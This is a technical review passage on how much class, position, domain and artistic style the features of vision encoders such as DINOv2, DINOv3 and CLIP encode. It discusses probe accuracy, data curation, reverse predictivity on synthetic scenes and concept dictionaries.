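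The k-NN accuracy of 83.5% shows that class strongly influences which of ImageNet's photographs are close together. It doesn't show that class outweighs domain, because k-NN can succeed even when domain accounts for most of the variance, as in the cat-and-dog example, provided the stored collection covers the new image's domain. ImageNet's stored photographs meet that condition here.

A low linear-probe score can also mislead. Dai and colleagues report 61.8% by k-NN but 43.1% by linear probe for MoCo v2, an older contrastive encoder. Oquab and colleagues, by contrast, remark that in their experience a linear probe does at least as well as k-NN. Given MoCo v2's k-NN score, poor probe settings are a more plausible explanation for its low probe score than missing class information.

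The class information in DINOv2 is also spread over many coordinates of the feature vector. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) measured how well individual coordinates pick out twelve broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as primates, flowers and vehicles. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random member of the group ranks above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. At least one coordinate exceeded 0.70 for nine of the groups in DINOv2 and for eleven in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. A combination of 50 coordinates separated animals from everything else with an AUC of 0.831 in DINOv2 and 0.977 in the supervised network. Training with labels evidently aligns classes more closely with individual coordinates, but a linear probe doesn't need that alignment because it can weight all the coordinates at once.

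### How much of the class structure comes from curation

Oquab and colleagues tested how much DINOv2's scores depend on its ImageNet-centred training set by training the largest model on four collections. Each run had the same number of steps, fewer than the final run. The table gives probe accuracy on ImageNet, iNaturalist 2018 (species of plants and animals) and Places205 (types of scene). The team did not use iNaturalist 2018 or Places205 for curation.

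| Training images | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVD-142M (curated) | 85.8% | 82.3% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet-22k | 85.9% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet-22k without the ImageNet-1k classes | 85.3% | 80.1% | 66.5% |
| 142 million random web images | 83.3% | 68.0% | 67.2% |

Removing all 1,000 test classes from the training images lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The network doesn't need to have trained on a category to separate it from others, although the roughly 20,000 remaining categories probably included close relatives of those removed. Training on random web images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, a modest loss that suggests most of the class structure would be there without any curation toward ImageNet.

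Accuracy on iNaturalist, which tests species recognition, fell by 14.3 points when the model was trained on random web images, while accuracy on scenes hardly changed. Telling similar plants apart seems to need much more specialised training data than telling a thousand assorted objects apart.

These are all probe scores, and a later ablation suggests that curation improves dominance more than decodability. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared a raw pool of public Instagram images with two ways of selecting from it. Retrieving images similar to chosen reference datasets raised probe accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 86.7%, and k-NN accuracy from 80.1% to 84.0%. Clustering the pool and sampling evenly from the clusters, which needs no reference datasets, raised probe accuracy to 85.4% but lowered k-NN accuracy to 79.4%. So a more varied training set made classes slightly easier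 to decode without bringing images of the same class closer together, while selecting images that resemble people's existing collections did both.

Even a random sample of web images carries some human guidance, because the way photographers frame their subjects supplies part of what a label would. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that an ordinary image search for "tiger" returns mostly centred tigers in standard poses, and that cups tend to have their handles on the right. This matters because matching two crops of an image works best when both show parts of one main object. In a cluttered street scene, the crops may show different things, and the loss still trains the network to treat them alike. In Lao's plot of ImageNet accuracy against the amount of training data for DINO-family models, accuracy rises as object-centred images are added and drops as more generic ones are added.

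### DINOv3 and later encoders

DINOv3 uses much the same training method as DINOv2 at a larger scale. Its main model has 6.7 billion weights, six times as many as DINOv2's, and outputs 4,096 numbers per image. Meta trained it on a mixture that includes 1.689 billion images selected by clustering. Siméoni and colleagues tested it at a higher image resolution than the 2023 comparison used, and the higher resolution also raised DINOv2's score.

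| Encoder | Text in training | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | No | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | No | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| Web-DINO | No | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Perception Encoder | Yes | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | Yes | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |

DINOv3 scores only 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs. The text-trained encoders still lead DINOv3 by less than a point on ImageNet and by 0.2 points on ImageNet-V2.

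DINOv3's ImageNet score should be treated with some caution because one training batch in ten consisted entirely of ImageNet-1k images, though without their labels. The DINOv2 team removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from the web data. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Meta documented no such step for DINOv3 and did not list the reference datasets it used for retrieval. Web-DINO, a DINOv2-style model with 7 billion weights, is a cleaner comparison because its image pool excluded copies of ImageNet and benchmark images. It still reached 85.9%, so the class structure in these models doesn't depend on training with the test collection. The near-equal scores on ImageNet-V2 are also reassuring about DINOv3.

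Results from 2026 are broadly consistent with earlier ones. *CanViT* (2026) trained new probes on the five smaller DINOv3 vision transformers and matched or exceeded the accuracy Meta had reported for each on ImageNet with revised labels. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for an encoder whose training data included MetaCLIP, a dataset built for training on captioned images. Self-supervised training on video seems to make object classes harder to read from the features. *MV-JEPA* (2026) reports 76.7% for a released encoder of this type, but its probe used only 200,000 of ImageNet's training images, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

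Siméoni and colleagues describe a plateau on ImageNet. The best frozen encoders all score between 88% and 90%, so the test no longer distinguishes them well.

### Finding classes without any labels

A linear probe uses over a million labels to find the directions that separate classes. If the distance between two images' features depends mainly on class, an algorithm should be able to find the classes without labels, by grouping images whose features are close together.

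Baydar and Akbas (2025), in *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles*, grouped images without labels using frozen DINOv2 features. For each image, they collected all the others within a fixed distance. They then trained 50 small classifiers to give an image and its neighbours the same cluster number, combined the 50 groupings into one, and trained a final classifier on the combined grouping. They used labels only for scoring, where they matched clusters to classes in the way that gave the highest total accuracy.

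The clusters matched the true classes for 70.4% of ImageNet's validation images and about 99% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method required the number of classes in advance, which a person sorting an unfamiliar collection wouldn't have. Still, 70% agreement across 1,000 classes shows that class has more than a faint influence on distance.

An experiment on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20, which contain the same images, shows the limits of this. CIFAR-100 sorts the images into 100 classes, and CIFAR-20 merges these into 20 broader ones, one of which groups clouds, forests, mountains and the sea as outdoor scenes. Clustering reached 88.1% with the 100 narrow classes but only 74.2% with the 20 broad ones, even though fewer classes should make the task easier. When Baydar and Akbas replaced the nearest neighbours with images that truly shared a broad class,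 the score for the first stage of the method rose from 70.6% to 97.1%. The features therefore contain enough information to put clouds with forests, but the distances between them don't reflect that grouping. Distance in DINOv2 matches classes defined by appearance much better than classes defined by use or convention.

Patch tokens also have some class structure. Oquab and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, on patches from several images of the same kind of object. The first direction separated the object from the background. When they repeated the analysis without the background, the leading directions matched the same parts of the object, such as the wings or head, across images. Models trained with text also have class information in their tokens, but it is less evenly distributed. When *RADIO1D* (2026) ran the ImageNet k-NN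 test on one token at a time, DINOv3's tokens did better on average than SigLIP 2's, but SigLIP 2 had three exceptional tokens that summarised the whole image.

Patch features can group by position in the image as well as by class. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2026) used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group patches from many images by their features alone. It compared eight self-supervised models, mainly on photographs labelled with 27 types of object and background. In MAE, patches from the bottom-left corner tended to fall into the same cluster whatever they showed. The effect was strongest in the "keys", internal vectors that a transformer uses to determine which patches exchange information, and it also appeared in DINOv2 and DINOv3. The clusters depended on position more than the true labels did, so the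 effect is not fully explained by real regularities, such as the sky usually being at the top. Yu and colleagues also found that class structure was often clearest in the middle layers, whereas most users take features from the last layer.

Longer training can improve the CLS token while making the patch tokens worse. In a DINOv3 training run, ImageNet accuracy from the CLS token rose throughout, but the accuracy of labelling individual patches started to fall after about 200,000 steps. Siméoni and colleagues added another loss to prevent this. Dai and colleagues trace the problem to the CLS token drawing mainly on a few informative patches, such as an animal's eyes and mouth. Those patches receive most of the training signal about the whole image, and errors are concentrated in the rest. For example, a wheel may be of little use for recognising a bus, so its patch receives little training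 signal to encode that it is part of one.

### Fine distinctions and unfamiliar images

Accuracy can vary a good deal between groups of images, which an ImageNet average doesn't show. When Oquab and colleagues tested DINOv2 on photographs of everyday things from 289 households in 54 countries, accuracy was 89.7% for homes in Europe and 74.0% for homes in Africa. The gap by income was larger, with 90.5% for the richest group and 67.4% for the poorest. A stove in a poor household may look quite unlike those in the training images, even though the class is the same and the picture is an ordinary photograph.

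The clearest negative result comes from *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues, 2026), which tried to grade emeralds by their inclusions, the flaws and deposits inside the stone. A certified gemologist had sorted 37 photographed stones into three grades: 21 with no visible inclusions, 9 with moderate ones and 7 with heavy ones. The study compared four frozen encoders of the same size and design. For each stone, a probe trained on the other 36 predicted its grade. The p-value is the share of 1,000 random shufflings of the grades that gave an AUC at least as high as the real grades did.

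| Encoder | Type of training | AUC | p-value | Stones changed by editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet labels | 0.768 | 0.003 | 19.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 0.735 | 0.011 | 38.1% |
| MAE | Images alone | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.0% |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.625 | 0.079 | 4.8% |

The last column reports a second experiment, in which Hackett and colleagues painted dark deposits into the photographs of the 21 clear stones, leaving the outline, lighting and background unchanged. The probe then stopped predicting "clear" for one stone with DINOv3 features and for eight with SigLIP 2 features.

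One possible explanation is that two random crops of a gem may show different inclusions, so training to match crops does little to make the network encode them. Hackett and colleagues also suggest that DINOv3's loss doesn't force the features themselves apart because it compares prototype shares, whereas SigLIP 2's loss compares feature vectors directly. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the encoders' training images also differed.

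With only 37 stones, the ranking of the encoders is uncertain. The reported accuracies correspond to 22 correct grades for the supervised encoder and 16 for DINOv3. Answering "clear" every time would have given 21, so even the best encoder's probe was barely useful for grading. Chance can easily produce a respectable score in a sample this small. Vectors of random numbers reached an AUC of 0.689 with one of the study's more flexible classifiers.

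DINOv3 features can work well even on unfamiliar subject matter. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) used frozen encoders to identify the stages of eye operations on video, with the same network on top of each encoder. DINOv3 features did better on average than those of a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The two larger DINOv3 models also beat I3D, a supervised video network common in surgical research, in all five test splits. Surgical stages differ in the instruments and actions on view, which are more like the differences between ImageNet classes than faint specks inside a stone are. The weak results seem to depend more on how small the relevant detail is than on how unfamiliar the image is, though two studies can't establish that.

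### Whether ImageNet scores predict results elsewhere

Within the DINOv2 family, ImageNet accuracy is a fairly good guide to accuracy on other datasets. It rises from 81.1% for the smallest model to 86.5% for the largest, and accuracy on iNaturalist and Places205 also improves with each increase in size.

ImageNet accuracy is a much weaker predictor of accuracy on other datasets when the models come from different families. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet in 2023, but DINOv2 was 8.6 points ahead on iNaturalist 2018, and OpenCLIP was 4.7 points ahead on car models and 5.3 on a set of scenes. Training on captions may well help most with categories that people often mention by name, and people rarely give the exact species of a moss in a caption.

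Siméoni and colleagues report ImageNet and iNaturalist 2021 scores for nine encoders. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.61, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most of that correlation comes from two weak models that rank last on both datasets. Among the other seven, whose ImageNet scores lie within two points of one another, the correlation is only 0.16. Of these seven, SigLIP 2 is second on ImageNet and last on iNaturalist, while DINOv2 is last on ImageNet and third on iNaturalist.

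Image search results diverge even further from ImageNet accuracy. On a difficult test of finding other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, DINOv3 scored 60.7 out of 100 and SigLIP 2 scored 25.1, although SigLIP 2 has slightly higher ImageNet accuracy. An ImageNet score can rule out a poor encoder, but choosing among good ones requires a test on the images and distinctions that matter to the user.

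## What a successful linear probe proves, tested on images with known factors

A linear probe can score well on features from an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes to locate objects in simple rendered scenes, using features from two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on labelled photographs and the other with random weights. The probes explained 93% of the variance in the objects' positions with the trained network and 95% with the random one. A probe trained on the raw pixels of each scene, shrunk to 32 by 32, explained 99.5%.

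### Why random features can be enough

Suppose a single number z, such as the horizontal position of a dolphin, determines an image. A random feature of that image might be a wave such as cos(3z + 0.4). No single wave is proportional to z, but a linear probe can find weights for many different waves so that their weighted sum approximates almost any smooth function of z, including z itself.

Kutluozen and colleagues restate a classical theorem that bounds the squared error of a linear readout from random features. The number of features that guarantees a given error grows in proportion to the number of factors, and doubling the number of features halves the bound. A linear probe can therefore succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the factors. In a simulation with two hidden numbers, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network only about 100 units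 wide.

Real encoders output at least several hundred numbers, but even with that many, random weights don't always match trained ones. On the rendered scenes, a well-tuned probe on the CLS token explained 91% of the variance in position with the base-sized DINOv3 model and 66% with an untrained copy. Comparing a model with an untrained copy therefore shows what training adds to decodability, but not whether the factors dominate the features or make up only a small part of them.

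### Predicting the features from the factors

To answer that question, Kutluozen and colleagues run the regression in the other direction, which they call reverse predictivity. Let z(x) be the list of known factors of image x, and f(x) its features. Fit the matrix W and constant μ that best predict the features from the factors. Then

R²(reverse) = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²

The numerator is the variance the factors fail to predict, and the denominator is the total variance of the features. R²(reverse) is therefore the share of feature variance that the factors predict linearly, so it measures dominance. If z is a set of class labels, the best prediction for each image is the average feature vector of its class, and R²(reverse) is the share of variance between class averages.

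In the earlier cat-and-dog example, R²(reverse) for class is the share of the variance due to class, 1/26. The value depends on the choice of images. On the photographs alone, class would account for all the variance, because domain doesn't vary among them.

A low value can simply mean that the features vary in many directions, since a few factors can account for only a few of those. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the features' principal directions, from largest to smallest, and let r be the number of independent factors. R²(reverse) cannot exceed

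C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where d is the number of feature dimensions. Dividing R²(reverse) by this ceiling makes encoders easier to compare. In the cat-and-dog example the ceiling for one factor is 25/26. Domain reaches all of it and class reaches 4%.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors lie along the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have. It rescales the r leading principal directions to the same variance and averages the fraction of each that is linear in the factors. In the example it is 0 for class, because the leading direction encodes only domain.

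The remaining test is transfer from one visual style to another.

The simulation shows how much these measures can differ from an ordinary probe score. With 1,024 features, a probe could read the two hidden numbers almost perfectly from all three versions of the network. But R²(reverse) was about 0.2 for the untrained version, 0.78 after training to report the two numbers, and 0.99 after the same training with a penalty on large weights. The penalty raises R²(reverse) because reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so training moves the factor to a direction with more variance. DINO's loss does not similarly favor any particular set of factors.

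### SVG-World: the same scenes in two styles

Testing real encoders this way requires images whose factors are all known. Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, which has 10,000 scenes in each of two cartoon styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. Every scene contains four people and two animals, which are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld and two horses in WestWorld. Each of these six figures has a horizontal position and a depth, which makes 12 position factors. The people also vary in facing direction and skin hue. Both styles use the same layout, so only the rendering differs.

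The results below are for the base-sized DINOv3 model, averaged over the two styles.

| Features | Forward R², trained | Forward R², untrained | Reverse R², trained | Reverse R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Average of patch tokens | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Forward R² is the ordinary probe score. These probes used a fixed penalty on large weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage. Its CLS score is therefore 0.33 here, compared with 0.66 with a well-tuned probe. The reverse scores hardly depend on the penalty.

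The 12 positions can be read accurately from the CLS token, but they account for only 18% of its variance. In AquaWorld, where R²(reverse) is 0.21 and the ceiling is 0.61, the factors reach 35% of the attainable share, compared with 5% for the untrained network. Training also moves the factors toward the leading directions, raising spectral concentration from 0.03 to 0.26.

Facing direction, skin hue and the 12 positions together determine every pixel within a style. The other 82% of the variance must therefore come from facing, hue, or nonlinear responses to position. For example, a feature that is high when the dolphin is in the middle of its range and low at both ends depends entirely on the dolphin's position, but has no linear relation to it. Such a feature is unexplained under reverse predictivity. A low score shows that the factors do not linearly explain most of the variance, but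 the encoder could still devote much of its capacity to them.

The probe transferred only partly between styles. On averaged patch features, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. Squaring these correlations gives roughly 83% and 42% of the variance explained. For the untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

Kutluozen and colleagues call the contribution of training style-invariant because the advantage over the untrained network was about the same within a style (0.41) as across styles (0.42). That description is generous, since the probe lost about half its explained variance across styles. The test was also lenient, because they first subtracted each style's average features, a step that would remove the domain coordinate entirely in the cat-and-dog example. Even then, the features' scales differed so much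 between styles that the raw predictions were far worse than always guessing the average position. On the CLS token, using half of the images from the new style to rescale the predictions brought R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other.

The table compares encoders. The results come from well-tuned probes and are averaged over both styles. Where a cell has two numbers, the second is for an untrained copy of the encoder. DeiT is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels.

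| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 | 38% | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 | 31% | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 | 26% | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 | 35% | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 | 27% | 0.26 / 0.02 |
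| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 | 27% | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.325 | 55% | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Among the three DINOv3 models, probes decode positions better from the larger ones, but positions account for a smaller share of the variance in their features. Ranking the models by probe score would therefore reverse their ranking by share of variance. Probes decode positions equally well from DINOv2 and the base DINOv3 model, but the DINOv3 probes transfer better.

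In the last two rows, an untrained CLIP transfers almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than the trained one. A high transfer score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to ignore style. The people and animals occupy the same parts of the picture in both styles, so a network can do well on this test by preserving the rough layout of the pixels.

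Raw pixels also give a reason not to treat reverse predictivity as a measure of quality. On SVG-World, the positions explain 17% of the variance in the shrunken images, close to DINOv3's 19%, and reach 42% of the ceiling, more than for any transformer in the table. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as necessary for linear dominance by the factors, but not as proof that an encoder has learned them.

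### Facial attributes, and simpler images

Object class might well account for more of the variance in DINOv2's features than position does, but SVG-World can't be used to test this. The closest test, by Kutluozen and colleagues, used 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat".

For the base DINOv3 model's CLS token, the attributes had a forward R² of 0.39 and accounted for 17% of the variance, or 28% of the ceiling. With averaged patch features, they reached 36% of the ceiling. CLIP reached 28%, and the untrained networks 7% to 11%. So the pattern on SVG-World isn't specific to cartoons or to positions. But every CelebA image is a photograph of a face, so these results don't cover differences between kinds of object or between photographs and drawings.

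On simpler images, the comparison with untrained networks can reverse. In dSprites, a collection of plain shapes that vary in size, rotation and position, the factors accounted for 61% of the variance in an untrained DINOv3 and 9% in the trained one, although they could be decoded better from the trained one. When so little varies in an image, a network that stays close to the pixels automatically gives the factors a large share of the variance. The result also depends on how the factors are coded as numbers. On 3D Shapes, another synthetic collection, the untrained network was far ahead under one coding and slightly behind under another.

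An earlier experiment by the same team, using cartoon faces, suggests that shape and colour transfer differently. A probe trained on DINOv3 features for a limited range of face sizes predicted sizes outside that range with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.20 for the untrained network. Probes on both networks failed to predict skin hue outside the training range, and the untrained network gave better predictions of skin saturation in every test. This limited evidence is consistent with DINOv3's geometry being more orderly for an object's shape than for its colour.

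### Recognising new combinations

Whether a probe trained on cat photographs, dog photographs and cat sketches can recognise a dog sketch depends on how the features combine class with domain. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) worked out how the features must be arranged for this to be possible.

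They consider k concepts with two values each, such as animal (cat or dog) and style (photograph or sketch), and probes trained by gradient descent with the usual classification loss. They require the probes to classify all 2ᵏ combinations correctly after training on only some of them, and to predict the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they trained on. A permitted subset can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or one combination plus the k others that differ from it in a single concept. With two concepts, both kinds of subset contain three of the four combinations.

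Under these conditions, each image's features must be a sum of one vector per concept:

f(dog sketch) = u(dog) + u(sketch)

and the change from cat to dog must be perpendicular to the change from photograph to sketch. The reason is that this kind of training converges to the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For the boundary to stay put when the mix of training groups changes, switching from photograph to sketch must not move an image toward or away from it. The converse also holds, so sums of perpendicular vectors are enough for a probe to generalise in this setting.

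The original cat-and-dog positions satisfy both conditions. Adding the sketch shift (0, −10) to the dog photographs at (−1, 5) gives (−1, −5), where the dog sketches are. Including one cat sketch in training, whose numbers add up to −4, is enough to rule out the faulty rule "cat if the two numbers add up to more than 5", which photographs alone could not rule out. In the flipped version, the same calculation predicts dog sketches at (−3, −5), but they are at (1, −5), so the features don't decompose this way.

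Uselis and colleagues then examined pretrained encoders, including two DINO, three DINOv2 and three DINOv3 models, and the text-trained families CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP. Of their three main datasets, PUG-Animal is the most relevant to class and style. It has computer-rendered images of 68 animals in 64 settings, at three sizes and with three surface textures (sky, grass and asphalt). The other two are dSprites and MPI3D, which has photographs of simple objects on a robot arm.

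They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the features of all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these vectors reproduced the features. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for pretrained encoders and between 0.12 and 0.42 for an untrained one. They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations of concept values and tested them on combinations left out of training. In all three datasets, probes were more accurate on the left-out combinations when the encoder had a higher R². This is a correlation across models, so a third property, such as general encoder quality, might improve both.

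The vectors for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so some overlap between concepts remains.

These R² values can't be compared directly with the much lower 0.18 on SVG-World, because Uselis and colleagues first discarded every direction their probes did not use and rescaled the rest to equal variance. Their result describes how class, background and texture combine within the part of the features that encodes them, not how large that part is. They also show that perfect probe accuracy doesn't guarantee the additive arrangement. In one constructed example, probes classify every combination correctly although the sums explain only 32% of the variance.

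The additive picture is also limited because a list of concepts doesn't record which property belongs to which object. When Kutluozen and colleagues put two cartoon faces at random places in one image, R² for each face's properties stayed below about 0.45, even with the trained DINOv3.

### Decodable does not mean used

Researchers often train a domain probe because they worry that a disease classifier relies on traces of the hospital. A high domain score does not establish that it does. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a short proof. Take any encoder h and classifier c, and attach an extra piece of information q(x), such as the domain label, to the features. Then let the classifier ignore it:

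h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u)

Every prediction stays the same, since c′ never uses the second part. Yet a probe on the new features can read q perfectly.

Sevetlidis did this on two image collections with four domains each. PACS, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains photographs, sketches, cartoons and paintings, and OfficeHome contains everyday objects. Attaching the domain label raised a domain probe's accuracy from 94.9% to 100% on PACS and from 66.7% to 100% on OfficeHome, without changing any class predictions.

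The construction is artificial because no real encoder receives the domain label as an input, but the cat-and-dog example shows the same thing without that extra input. The probe that ignores the domain coordinate and the rule that adds the two numbers use the same features, so no measurement of the features alone could distinguish them.

Sevetlidis also compared networks that received no extra label. The task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Each network started from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's labels and then learned the task under a different constraint, with ten runs per method. "Worst-group accuracy" is a network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

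| Training method | Accuracy | Background probe | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.7% | 88.7% | 59.0% |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 55.2% |
| Information bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 54.5% |
| Penalty on changes under augmentation | 89.0% | 89.3% | 63.1% |
| Contrastive training with labels | 88.8% | 89.3% | 60.0% |

The networks with the least background information did worst on the hardest group. They should have done best if a probe's ability to read the background from a network's features meant that the network relied on it. Worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 points, so the table doesn't show that background information helps, but it does give a reason to distrust a background probe as a measure of robustness.

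A low domain score is more informative than a high one. If a linear classifier's average scores differ between domains with the same mix of classes, a linear probe can detect the domain from those scores. So if no linear probe can detect the domain from the features, no linear classifier trained on them relies on domain in this way. A high score shows that domain information is available, but to find out whether a particular classifier uses it, one has to examine the classifier's weights, or change an image's domain while keeping its class and see whether the prediction changes.

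### Which concepts a class probe uses

Examining a probe's weights directly is not very revealing, because a single coordinate of DINOv2's output rarely has a clear meaning. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, therefore translated the features into a larger vocabulary. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each token's vector a as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long list of fixed vectors:

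a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂₀₀₀d₃₂₀₀₀

Only about eight of the 32,000 weights are nonzero for each token. Each fixed vector d is a "concept", and researchers infer its meaning from the images and places where its weight is large. With ImageNet photographs, this dictionary reproduced over 88% of the variance in a base-sized DINOv2 model.

The dictionary makes a linear probe easy to take apart. If a class has probe weights w, its score is w · a, which is approximately the sum of zⱼ(w · dⱼ) over all concepts. Fel and colleagues averaged each concept's contribution over many images to rank the concepts by importance. (A concept that was equally active in every image could rank high without helping to distinguish classes, so the ranking isn't quite a measure of discriminating power.)

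Class probes used a wider range of concepts than probes for outlining objects or estimating depth. Many of the important concepts were objects or parts of objects. But for several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the top three concepts also included what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active all over the image except on the animal. When the researchers masked the animal, the concept disappeared from the background, so it depends on the animal being present.

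A heat map of an Elsewhere concept can wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on the background. It would highlight the grass around a rabbit, although the masking test shows that the classifier doesn't recognise rabbits by grass. By the final layer, a patch token contains information from the whole image, so the location of a signal doesn't reveal what caused it.

Two related studies also found class structure in DINOv2's features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) introduced the method used to build the 32,000-concept dictionary. The method makes results more stable by keeping each concept close to real feature vectors. In a smaller dictionary of 16,000 concepts, the study found one cluster for the ears, eyebrows and cheeks of animals, and another for the area underneath things as different as zebras and aeroplanes. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) examined all the tokens from images in ten ImageNet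 classes. A plot of the three leading directions showed the classes, although these directions held only 24% of the variance. The ten classes were quite different from one another, and all the images were photographs, so differences between photographs and drawings could not take up the leading directions.

Individual concepts deserve some caution, because retraining a dictionary from a different random state can produce partly different concepts that describe the features about equally well. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2. With about 32 active concepts per token, five methods reproduced at least 93% of the variance, but their consistency between restarts ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 on one measure.

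Fel and colleagues also doubt that a list of independent directions is the right description. Some of their opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts, point in nearly opposite directions. They propose that each token is a sum of several blends. For example, one blend might place a token near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours and a third near "fluffy" among textures. If so, a concept is a region around a typical example, and a linear probe only approximates the region's boundary. The proposal resembles the additive arrangement that Uselis and colleagues derived, since class and texture contribute separate terms, but it is still a hypothesis.

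The dictionary also has concepts for how an image looks as a whole. The DINOv2 version that Fel and colleagues studied has four "register" tokens, extra vectors that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any patch. Hundreds of concepts were active only on the registers, and they seemed to respond to lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. Only one concept was active solely on the CLS token, and it was present in every image. Most users discard the registers, but the CLS and patch tokens may still encode style. Fel and colleagues identified these concepts by looking at examples, and a dictionary that leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained can easily miss fainter traces of style in those tokens.

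## How much artistic style and texture the features keep

Some of the concepts that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 seemed to respond to artistic style, but that doesn't show how well the features separate one style from another. Most studies that test this use WikiArt, an online collection of paintings with crowd-sourced style labels.

### Recognising a movement or recognising the painter

If the paintings nearest to a Dalí in feature space are Surrealist, the features may encode something that Surrealist paintings share, or the neighbours may just be other Dalís. Studies usually split paintings at random into a labelled set and a test set, so many painters have works in both, and a high score could have either cause.

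Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, distinguished between these explanations using 320 paintings from four movements, with eight painters per movement and ten works per painter. Each painting received the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. One version of the test allowed any other painting as a neighbour, while the other excluded works by the same painter. The last column of the table shows how often the same procedure named the right painter when the painter's other works were allowed.

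| Movement | CLIP, all works | CLIP, painter excluded | DINOv2, painter excluded | CLIP, naming the painter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 40.0% |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% | 76.3% | 23.8% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% | 37.5% | 51.3% |
| All four | 86.9% | 76.6% | 73.1% | 46.6% |

Excluding the painter lowered CLIP's score by about 10 points overall, but by 20 points on Surrealism and only 4 on Impressionism. A little of this drop is unrelated to recognising painters, because removing the painter's ten works leaves 70 paintings from the right movement and 80 from each of the others, which slightly favours a wrong answer.

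CLIP's features identified the right painter for 46.6% of the works, compared with about 3% by chance, so they contain plenty of information about individual painters that could inflate a style score. Arshile Gorky is the clearest case. The features identified 90% of his works as his, but placed only 20% of them in Abstract Expressionism when his other works were excluded. Pollock, Rothko and Newman are also distinctive, yet CLIP placed all their works in the correct style under the same condition. Across the 32 painters, recognisability had almost no correlation (0.06) with style accuracy.

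Ashton suggests that Impressionists share a way of painting, as do Cubists, whereas Surrealists share the idea of depicting dream logic, which each painted differently. If so, Surrealist paintings may have little common appearance for any encoder to find. Consistent with this, all four encoders in the study did worst on Surrealism, including a larger CLIP model and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels.

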